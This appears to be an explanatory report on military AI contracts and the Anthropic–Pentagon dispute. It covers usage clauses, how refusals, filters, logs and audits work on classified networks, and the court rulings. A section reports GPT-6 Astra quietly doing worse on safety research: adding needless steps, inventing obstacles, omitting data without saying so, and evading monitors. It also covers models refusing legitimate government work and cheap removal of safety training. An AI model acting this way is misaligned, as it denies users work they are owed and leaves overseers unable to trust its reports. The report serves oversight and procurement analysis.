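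The law itself leaves a gap in protection for citizens' data. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read the ruling as covering data it buys. Data brokers sell records that phone apps collect, so an agency can buy information that it might need a warrant to demand. In his February statement, Amodei describes purchases of data on Americans' movements, web browsing and associations, and argues that AI changes their significance because a model can assemble scattered records into a picture of anyone's life.

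Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agrees that intelligence agencies can do this now. He explained on social media how a government lawyer might justify continuing the practice despite OpenAI's amendment. FISA defines electronic surveillance technically, in terms of acquiring communications, so analysing lawfully purchased records might not count as "surveillance". "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest following someone over time, so a single search of past records might not count as either. Carson thought officials might not read the clause this way, and that it would be a real improvement if they applied it in good faith.

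### The government's argument

Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, stated the government's principle in a post reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic and the DoW*. Technology deep inside the military must be "under the exclusive control of our duly elected/appointed leaders". He argued that decisions about war belong to people who answer to voters. In his view, the law already limits those people, so a company's terms amount to a second set of rules written by people nobody elected. He also argued that a commander can't depend on a system with private terms, because those terms can change and people can interpret them differently.

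The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor able to withhold, alter or put conditions on access to critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it.

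Anthropic accepts the first premise. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, writes that operational decisions are the military's job and that his two exceptions concern "high-level usage areas". But the premise only establishes who decides how to use a weapon, and does not oblige anyone to supply one. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called Lewin's principle "entirely defensible" and said the way to enforce it was to decline business with firms that reject it. The second premise is weaker for autonomous weapons than for most things, because the main limit on them is the Pentagon's own directive.

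"Veto" is also a poor description of the terms Anthropic wanted. According to the court, Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor block a forbidden use, so the limit was only a contract term. OpenAI, by contrast, runs filters that can refuse a request and says that it could terminate the contract if the government broke it. If the danger is a supplier's control over access, the arrangement the Pentagon signed with OpenAI creates more of it.

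The government still has a serious argument that usage terms create uncertainty. An officer who has to decide overnight whether a search counts as "mass" surveillance will ask a lawyer, who may want to ask the company. Military needs also change. A force under attack from hundreds of drones may need software that fires faster than people can approve, and a clause agreed before that threat arose could prevent its use.

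### The developer's argument

Anthropic also makes three arguments. The first is that a developer knows its product's limits. In an email of 15 January, Amodei told Michael that the proposed restrictions came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and not from second-guessing military expertise. The second is that the law has not caught up with what AI can do with personal data. The third is that any seller may decline to sell for a particular purpose, just as the Pentagon may decline to buy.

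The Pentagon can reply that knowing a model's faults is a reason to disclose them and test for them, not to forbid a use. A developer knows the model, but the military knows the weapon, the enemy and the rules its operators follow, much of which is secret. This reply depends on the Pentagon testing carefully, and the January memorandum gives some reason to doubt that it will. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release and told commanders that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A later section weighs the evidence on how reliable the models are.

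There is a better objection to the claim that the law lags. Congress may not have restricted the purchase of Americans' data because the votes aren't there, in which case a company that writes the restriction into a contract gets a policy that its side did not win. Another company could use the same reasoning to forbid something that most voters want. Anthropic would answer that it binds only its own product, which is convincing when there are several suppliers but less so when there is one. In February 2026 Claude was the only model on the systems the military uses for its most sensitive work, Axios reported. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, which weakens both this objection and the government's claim that one firm's refusal endangers troops.

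The two exceptions therefore need separate defences. Anthropic's own reasoning suggests that the weapons restriction should expire, or at least be reviewed, when models become reliable enough. The surveillance restriction doesn't depend on reliability. The Pentagon's strongest objection to it is democratic, but it is hard to argue that such a clause is unacceptable in principle when the Pentagon accepted a similar limit from OpenAI three days after Anthropic's deadline.

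### Four uses under the clauses

The table shows how the terms would probably apply to four uses. The answers for OpenAI and Google are based on partial texts, and the first column assumes that the use has passed any official review it needs.

| Use | Any lawful use, no exceptions | Anthropic's two exceptions | OpenAI's amended terms | Google's reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching bought location data on Americans | Allowed | Forbidden if the search is "mass" | Forbidden as OpenAI reads it; disputed | Discouraged; perhaps allowed with human oversight |
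| Ranking targets for a human to approve | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A drone that picks a target after losing its link | Allowed | Forbidden | Cannot run on board, because the model is cloud-only | Discouraged without "appropriate" oversight |
| Planning a cyber operation | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, but not for the NSA | Allowed |

Suppose an analyst wants to use data bought by the Pentagon to find out whose phones were near a naval base on three particular nights. Most of the phones belong to Americans. A bare any-lawful-use clause would allow the search, subject to the agency's own rules. Whether Anthropic's terms allow it depends on the word "mass". Checking one suspected spy's phone would probably be acceptable, but sorting through a city's phones to find suspects would not. OpenAI would say its amendment forbids the search, but Carson's imagined lawyer would answer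 that a search with no named target tracks nobody. Both sides could avoid the argument by writing down which kinds of data the model may search and whether a search must begin with a named person.

Ranking targets causes the least difficulty, because a human makes the decision. The restrictions all concern removing the human, and none of the published wording specifies how much work the human must do. If one officer had approved all 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, that officer would have had 86 seconds for each. Twenty officers sharing the work would have had about 29 minutes per target. Staff may have approved many of the targets beforehand. Human approval did not protect the school in Minab, whose database label was out of date. A developer that cares about this use would do better to ask what evidence the approving officer sees, and how recent it must be, than to ask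 for a human in the loop.

If a drone loses its link and attacks a target an operator has already chosen, the directive treats it as semi-autonomous, like many missiles in service today, and Anthropic's exception probably wouldn't apply. If the drone finds its own target after losing the link, it is an autonomous weapon, which the directive would permit after review but Anthropic would not.

OpenAI's cloud-only rule is a stronger safeguard here than its contract language, because a drone with no link can't reach a model in the cloud. But the rule would not stop a cloud model from directing drones over a working link, or from helping to write the software that takes over when the link fails. In those cases the only remaining safeguard would be the clause about human control, and the directive requires human judgment, not control. Anthropic's public policy requires civilian customers' dangerous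 machines to stop or hold a safe state if the connection fails. A military contract could state just as plainly what a drone does when it loses its link.

None of the restrictions is much of an obstacle to planning a cyber operation. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive operations, and Amodei lists cyber operations among the work the company is proud of. OpenAI's three red lines don't mention them, though its filters might still refuse some requests. The NSA would need a new agreement with OpenAI because it is an intelligence agency, but US Cyber Command, which works closely with the NSA, is a military command.

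A model can now carry out the operation itself, acting as an agent that breaks into networks without anyone approving each step. Anthropic's exception covers only lethal weapons, so it might not apply to an agent that shuts down a power grid, even if people die as a result. OpenAI's clause on high-stakes decisions applies only where existing rules require a human to approve them. A developer that wants a person to authorise each attack on a network would have to negotiate a separate clause.

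## Keeping safety commitments after delivery

A use restriction achieves little unless someone would notice a breach and could act on it. Anthropic had to trust the Pentagon to respect the company's two exceptions, because it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. OpenAI claims that it can check whether its red lines are respected. The two companies deliver their models differently, and the delivery method determines how many of a developer's safeguards still work on a classified network.

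### Refusals and filters

Developers train their models to decline certain requests. This training is stored in the weights, so it works on any network without a connection to the company. But the model has only the text it is given. In the example of the phones near a naval base, that might be a table of device numbers, times and coordinates, with no sign that the owners are American. An analyst can also split a job into steps that each look innocent. Trained refusals therefore work best on plainly dangerous requests, such as one for a nerve gas recipe. They are much less effective against mass surveillance, where the objection is to the scale and purpose of the work.

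A model's built-in refusals also sometimes block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Intelligence work presumably triggers more false refusals than most work. *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), on the opinion site PJ Media, lists threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence among the material that Claude declined to handle. Anthropic responded with Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that it says "refuse less" when working with classified information.

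Filters, also called classifiers, are separate programs that read what goes into a model and what comes out. They can flag a request or block it, and a developer can change them without retraining the model. Commercial Claude has filters that can intervene as the user types. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. OpenAI runs its own filters for the Pentagon, while Google has agreed to adjust its filters when the government asks. *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (Axios, 2026) quotes the public objection of Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner that Google "can't veto usage".

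Even an accurate filter creates a lot of work. Suppose a headquarters sends 100,000 prompts a day, one of them breaks the rules, and the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. Reviewers then get about 500 false alarms for one real breach. At three minutes each, checking the false alarms takes 25 hours of work a day from people with security clearances. If the filter blocks requests instead of flagging them, it stops about 500 legitimate tasks a day.

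### Logs, staff and audits

A full record of prompts and answers would settle most disputes about a breach, but on a classified network the record is itself classified and the customer keeps it. Developers rely on such records elsewhere. For example, OpenAI protects its Astra models against misuse by civilian users with trained refusals, filters and "offline" detection, which presumably means searching stored conversations for misuse.

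As a compromise, the customer could send the developer monthly counts of prompts flagged, reviewed and confirmed as breaches, without any text. The counts might still be sensitive, since a sudden jump could reveal an operation, but they would show whether anyone was reviewing the alerts. Neither the counts nor the logs would show what happened to the answers, such as whether an analyst checked a ranked list of buildings.

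OpenAI also promises to keep security-cleared engineers and safety researchers "in the loop". They may be able to read material that uncleared colleagues cannot. OpenAI does not say how many there will be, which logs they may open or whether they can stop a use they object to. An engineer who sees a forbidden use can't describe the classified details to an uncleared chief executive or company lawyer. The contract should therefore name cleared people on both sides whom the engineer can report to, and set a deadline for a reply.

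Audit rights get less attention than they deserve. The clauses that OpenAI has published give the company none. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports that Google's contract denies it any right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. An audit would fit that wording, because an auditor reviews decisions after officers have made them. The Pentagon's inspector general could carry out the audit with help from one of the developer's specialists who has security clearance. If the Pentagon objects that this would let a supplier see its operations, it could limit the specialist to explaining how the model behaves and leave the operational files to the inspector general.

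Software can enforce some limits without an auditor. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds of human attention before an AI weapon acts, so that the operator doesn't simply approve whatever the system proposes. A programmer could easily enforce the delay by disabling the approval button for five seconds and recording each wait. By itself this is a weak safeguard, because one officer could still approve the 1,000 targets of the Iran war's first day in 83 minutes.

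### Updates and the right to leave

Anthropic cannot change a copy of Claude after delivering it. In April 2026 the company told an appeals court that it had no "kill switch" for deployed models, Axios reports. To change anything, it has to train a new model, which the customer then installs in place of the old one. Before installation, the Pentagon and the cloud provider test the new model by comparing its answers to realistic prompts with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

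Control over updates therefore mostly lets a supplier withhold the next version. Withholding it would matter a little more each month as rivals improved, but the customer could continue the forbidden use in the meantime. The customer also worries about this power. The appeals court that ruled for the Pentagon in September 2026 reasoned that the military can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

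A developer that runs a model in the cloud can change the model's behaviour at any time. This gives the developer more control, but officers who tested the system last week cannot be sure its filters are the same this week. A fair contract might freeze the model version, require notice before the developer changes a filter, and let the customer return to the previous version for some months. Urgent security repairs would need an exception.

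A supplier's last resort is to end the contract. OpenAI says it has the right to do this, but it would first have to learn of a breach. It could then cut off a cloud service, but a copy of the model inside the customer's network would keep working until the customer deleted it. Claude was still in use in Maven three months after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic.

A company may also hesitate to leave troops without a tool they depend on. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one. A termination clause could include the same help, with a fixed handover period during which the use restrictions still apply.

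### Cloud, closed copy or published weights

| Means of enforcement | Cloud that the developer runs | Copy inside the customer's network | Openly published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Stay in place | Stay in place unless the customer retrains the model | The customer can train them away |
| Filters | Developer runs and updates them | Customer runs them | Customer decides whether to have any |
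| Logs | Cleared company staff may have access | Customer only | Customer only |
| Updates | Developer can make them at any time | Customer tests and installs each version | Customer takes them or not |
| Ending access | Developer can switch the service off | Customer must delete the copy | Impossible |

The first column follows OpenAI's account of its arrangement. OpenAI says it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. But its filters run on classified prompts, so their alerts will generally be classified too, and verification depends on those few cleared employees. OpenAI also criticises rivals for removing safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies. This describes Claude Gov reasonably well, since it has no filter that can block a request, although Anthropic still trained the model for safety.

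In the middle column, keeping the safety commitments depends largely on whether the customer may retrain its copy. An armed force has good reasons to adapt a model to its own documents, but further training can weaken the model's refusals, even by accident. The contract should state who may retrain the model and who tests it afterwards.

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses nearly all control over the model. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Meta's licence also did not stop Chinese military researchers from adapting a Llama model. The developer therefore has to meet its safety commitments before publication, by choosing what to test and what to leave out of the training data.

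The Pentagon now wants such models as well. Emil Michael told CNBC that open-source AI was "a new effort here at the department", according to Breaking Defense. A supplier cannot withdraw a model once the Pentagon holds its weights, but the Pentagon then has to do the testing, filtering and repair that a developer would otherwise do.

### What the safety frameworks require

The largest developers publish frontier safety frameworks, policies that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what safeguards a model must have before release. These frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or carries out major cyberattacks. Surveillance and autonomous weapons are mostly left to usage policies and contracts, so a developer can follow its framework exactly and still supply a model for either use.

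OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates dangerous abilities as High or Critical. Under the April 2025 version, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical also needs them during development. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes an assessment in which OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for AI self-improvement and for biological and chemical threats. Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a "critical capability level" needs a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable, before external launch.

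In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy explicitly allowed reduced safeguards for trusted users if other controls gave equivalent assurance. Its examples included vetting users, securing access, monitoring and keeping logs. A classified network provides strong vetting and access control. Monitoring is harder because Anthropic can't see the prompts or the risk scores, so the military would have to do it and show that it does. Anthropic has since revised the policy, and a buyer should ask which provision now covers its version of the model.

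Anthropic says Claude Gov went through "the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models, but its announcement gives no results. OpenAI says it does not give the Pentagon "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. Its account of the agreement does not mention separate tests of the version the Pentagon uses. Press reports of Google's contract do not say whether Google tests a model again after adjusting its filters.

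"The same testing" could mean two different kinds of test. Some tests measure ability, such as how much a model could help an expert grow a dangerous virus, and loosening refusals hardly changes their results. Others measure safeguards, such as how long a determined user needs to get that help out of the model, and a model that refuses less will usually do worse on them. The government version therefore needs its own safeguard test results, published or at least shared.

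It is often reasonable for a model to refuse fewer requests from military users. Officers planning a defence against nerve gas need answers that a developer would withhold from the public, and they work under security rules that ordinary customers don't. But a rogue insider could still misuse the model, or a thief could copy its weights. A model that refuses less would be more useful to either of them, so the developer has an interest in how the customer guards its copy.

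### Why the customer sees a defect

If a model refused to sort incoming reports during an attack because they describe killing, the air-defence team using it would see a malfunction. The majority in the September appeals ruling accepted the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might design Claude to "prevent it from performing national-security functions", as quoted in Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority counted the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude as "manipulating" the product. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court also cited past refusals, although Anthropic had resolved them.

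Michael told the California court that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its red lines. A commander facing incoming missiles has no time for that call. If a company is willing to make exceptions for emergencies, it should write them into the contract in advance, with conditions that an officer can apply alone.

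A military customer can also measure how often a model wrongly refuses tasks. If it runs 3,000 realistic tasks and gets no wrongful refusal, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. On urgent systems, it can set filters to flag requests without blocking them, as Claude Gov's monitor does. It can also keep a second developer's model as a backup, but developers train their models in similar ways, so text that triggers refusals in one may well trigger them in another.

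### Refusing openly and quietly doing less

When a model openly refuses a task, the user knows to try something else. The user gets no such warning if the model appears to cooperate but does worse work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had underperformed in this way on AI safety research. The study did not cover military work.

Staff noticed the problem in August, when Astra added needless preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. A project to evaluate sabotage by AI models stalled for days until the researcher switched to another model. OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16%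 in the other. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

The researchers then removed groups of runs to see where the gap came from. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, gives the results:

| Runs included | Gap in items completed |
|---|---|
| All | 6 percentage points |
| Excluding open refusals | 5 |
| Also excluding runs where Astra's written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
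| Also excluding runs with even a brief ethical doubt in the reasoning | 0.75 |

Most of the shortfall came from runs in which Astra expressed some unease and then did less without recording a decision to do so. OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of the sessions that staff had complained about. According to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI found no sign of a strategy to obstruct safety research and thinks excessive caution is the most likely explanation. It also found that the gap had grown from almost nothing during reinforcement learning, the training stage where an automated grader rewards some answers over others, but it could not identify the exact cause.

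It is unknown whether anything similar happens in military work. There is some reason to suspect it might, because targeting and intelligence work can raise ethical doubts at least as easily as safety research can, and military instructions often demand care. The danger would be an intelligence summary that looks complete but omits a few reports. In one of OpenAI's cases, GPT-6 Astra left part of the requested data out of an export and decided not to mention the omission. In an assessment quoted by thezvi, OpenAI found its newer GPT-6.2 models more likely than Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work.

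A military buyer could copy the design of OpenAI's test by writing pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the setting is military or civilian, then having people who don't know which is which grade the results. Detecting a gap of 16% against 10% would take roughly 500 graded items in each version, and more if items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The buyer would have to repeat the test for every new model, since the problem appeared between one OpenAI model and the next. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so the tasks should look as much like daily work as possible.

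### A checklist for contract officers and safety teams

| Question | Poor answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Could a log show a breach of this restriction? | "No mass surveillance" | "No search of Americans' data unless it starts from a named person" |
| Which version did the developer test? | The civilian model | The delivered version, with results for safeguards as well as abilities |
| Who controls the filters? | "Adjusted on request" | A named owner on each side, written notice of changes, and a list of systems where filters only flag |
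| How often does the model wrongly refuse? | "Rarely" | A measured rate on the customer's own tasks |
| Does it quietly do less on military work? | "We have had no complaints" | Paired tests for every new version |
| Who reads the logs? | The unit that uses the model | An office outside the chain of command, which sends the developer counts |
| Whom can a cleared engineer tell about a breach? | "The usual channels" | Named cleared people on both sides and a deadline for a reply |
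| Who may retrain the model? | No clause | Named offices, with new tests before use |
| Who can audit, and when? | "By mutual agreement" | The inspector general, with a date for the first audit |
| What happens in an emergency? | A call to the company | Exceptions written in advance that an officer can apply alone |
| What happens when the contract ends? | "Services cease" | A fixed handover period with the restrictions still in force, then proof that the customer has deleted its copy |

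## When talks fail: the exclusion of Anthropic and the two court rulings

After Anthropic's refusal, the Pentagon twice designated the company a supply chain risk, under two different laws, although it could have bought from another supplier. Such a designation is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, and it allows the government to exclude that product. A court in California struck down one designation in August 2026, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other four weeks later.

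### Ten days in February and March

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic staff. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, described the meeting to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and the government has not disputed her account. She said Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

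Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump wrote on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology at once. Agencies that depended on it, such as the Pentagon, got six months to do so. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to make the designation, and that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred even a caterer at an army base from using Claude.

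Civilian agencies began to comply within hours. The personnel office blocked Claude, and State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything "ASAP".

Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo afterwards, on Monday 2 March, explaining how the risk had grown. He said Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for a role in approving operations, and used the press against the Pentagon while talks continued. He also said its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during an active operation. He warned that the company could disable or alter the model during fighting.

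Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. The company says in its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026) that one determination reached it only on 19 March. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave military offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and extended the ban to contractors' defence work. The California court dates this order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny, following the appeals opinion, gives 6 March. Either way, the 180 days ended at the start of September.

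Michael kept negotiating after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat. Two days later, on the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft: "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two courts

Section 3252 of Title 10 is the older of the two laws. Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified military networks, according to the legal site Lawfare. It lets the Defense Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence or for commanding forces.

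The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers information technology more generally. The Pentagon used section 4713 of Title 41, which comes from that act. The two laws look similar, but their wording differs.

| | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
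| Required finding | Exclusion is necessary and nothing less intrusive is reasonably available | The same |
| Warning to the supplier | The law itself requires none, but Congress must get an explanation | Normally notice and a chance to reply first, unless the need is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | The appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Designation set aside on 27 August | Designation upheld on 25 September |

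Neither law gave Trump or Hegseth what they had announced online. Section 3252 does not cover other agencies or contractors' non-military business. According to Lawfare, the 2018 act allows a government-wide ban only if the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence issue their own orders. There is no sign that they did.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the 2018 act go straight to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Its other challenges, to the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, went to the trial court in California.

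The courts disagreed almost at once. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is under way. It barred agencies from "implementing, applying, or enforcing" Trump's order and restored the situation that existed before 27 February, but the Pentagon could still lawfully switch to other AI suppliers. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency pause of the injunction.

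On 8 April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This left Anthropic protected from one designation while the other stayed in force.

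### Judge Lin: retaliation, no hearing, no real threat

Lin decided the California case on 27 August without a trial, because the facts she relied on were not in dispute. She ruled for Anthropic on almost everything.

Lin's main finding was that the government had punished the company for speaking, which the First Amendment forbids. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Trump had called it "radical left". Michael's memo listed the company's statements to the press among the reasons the risk had increased. The government answered that it had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, and would have done the same if the company had refused without speaking publicly. Lin did not believe this. Anthropic's two restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave it a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.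 Nobody had recorded any concern about supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

One step in Lin's argument is weaker. The government had told her it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. She took this as a concession that the company would have been excluded even if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms, so its refusal could not have been the real cause. But on 24 February Hegseth had offered to let Anthropic avoid exclusion by accepting those terms.

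Lin also found that due process entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to reply before the government damaged its reputation and barred it from competing for contracts. She relied partly on an August ruling by the same appeals court in Washington, in favour of Hesai, a company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Michael's memo assumed that Anthropic could access a model it had already delivered, and at a hearing the company could have shown him that it can't.

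Lin held that section 3252 covers covert attacks by hostile parties, so it does not apply to a supplier that argues openly over contract terms. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules. Hegseth declared that nothing less intrusive would work, but the Pentagon had not recorded the alternatives it considered. Its regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael, who runs research and engineering, wrote it while he was negotiating with the company.

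She concluded that the stated reasons were probably a pretext, and the best evidence for that is how the government's story changed. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future model, and they agreed that its technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI system.

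Lin set aside the designation and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which the government conceded had no basis in law. She also granted a permanent injunction. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and repeated that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

### The appeals court: motive does not matter

The three appeals judges had shown their leanings at a hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worrying that it "might not work in ways the government wants". On 25 September the panel ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one, and Katsas wrote the opinion.

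The case depended largely on the meaning of the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word must mean something hostile because it appears in a list with sabotage and malicious code. Katsas disagreed, reading it as covering what a supplier does to a product, whatever the reason. On his reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. He called this a "certainty" and not merely a risk. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him accepting that the company did it "with noble intentions".

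The majority next had to find a danger to national security. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with a delivered model, but the judges thought Anthropic's control over training and later versions was enough, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. They cited tasks that Claude had refused for government users and a disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad. In the central sentence, quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas called Anthropic "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage".

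This seems to conflict with Lin's finding that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two restrictions, but both can be true, since a company that cannot control a delivered model can still train the next one to refuse more requests. However, the Pentagon tests each new version before installing it, and nobody has published evidence that Anthropic trained its government models to enforce the two restrictions. Katsas did not need such evidence because he was asking whether Hegseth's conclusion had enough support, not whether it was right, and courts are especially reluctant to overrule a Defense Secretary on security during a war.

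The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. In its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI. It also reasoned that Hegseth had found an urgent need that justified acting first, and that the Pentagon had then promptly given the company its reasons and a chance to contest them. If Anthropic is right that one determination took 16 days to arrive, the notice seems less prompt than the majority found.

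### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, also appointed by a Republican president, thought the majority had stretched the law far beyond its purpose. She said Congress passed the 2018 act to protect government systems from things like sabotage by foreign adversaries, and an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product is not doing that. A contractor in Anthropic's position, she wrote, would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

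Her concern about scope is hard to answer. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading they all manipulate their products. The filters that OpenAI runs for the Pentagon, which it can change at any time, arguably fit the definition better than Claude does. In practice, the remaining limits are the findings a Secretary must make about necessity and alternatives, which the majority did not examine closely. The best reply rests on the statute's wording. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had earlier written "an adversary", and it attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list. This suggests that Congress wanted the newer law to reach further, though perhaps not this far.

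On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling hands the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians backed Anthropic (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). The America First Policy Institute backed the Pentagon, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026).

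The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The reaction of contractors makes that hard to accept. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published two days later, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few for a firm forecast, but Henderson's dissent probably helps Anthropic's chances. The court appears not to have decided on the request by early December.

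### How both rulings can stand

Lin and Katsas ruled on different designations under different laws. Katsas pointed out that "adversary" in section 3252 implies hostility, while "any person" in the 2018 act does not. So, on the same facts, the 2018 act can cover a supplier that section 3252 does not. Lin also ruled on the two social media orders, which were not before the appeals court.

| Situation | Position after both rulings |
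|---|---|
| A Pentagon office wants to buy Claude | Excluded |
| A contractor wants to use Claude in its work for the Pentagon | Forbidden |
| The same contractor wants to use Claude for a bank | Allowed |
| A civilian agency wants to buy Claude | Allowed |

The last row already matters in practice, because Anthropic signed its agreement with the rest of the government in October. As a caveat to the third row, Lin noted that the Pentagon could enforce Hegseth's wider ban quietly by not renewing the contracts of firms that ignored it, and that this would be hard to prove.

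The rulings are harder to reconcile on the constitutional questions. Lin found that Anthropic's speech caused the exclusion, whereas the majority found that its refusal did. Good evidence supports both findings. Hegseth's threat of designation supports the majority, because he made it two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the contract term. But the dispute was already in the newspapers by then, and Michael's memo treats press coverage as part of the risk, which supports Lin.

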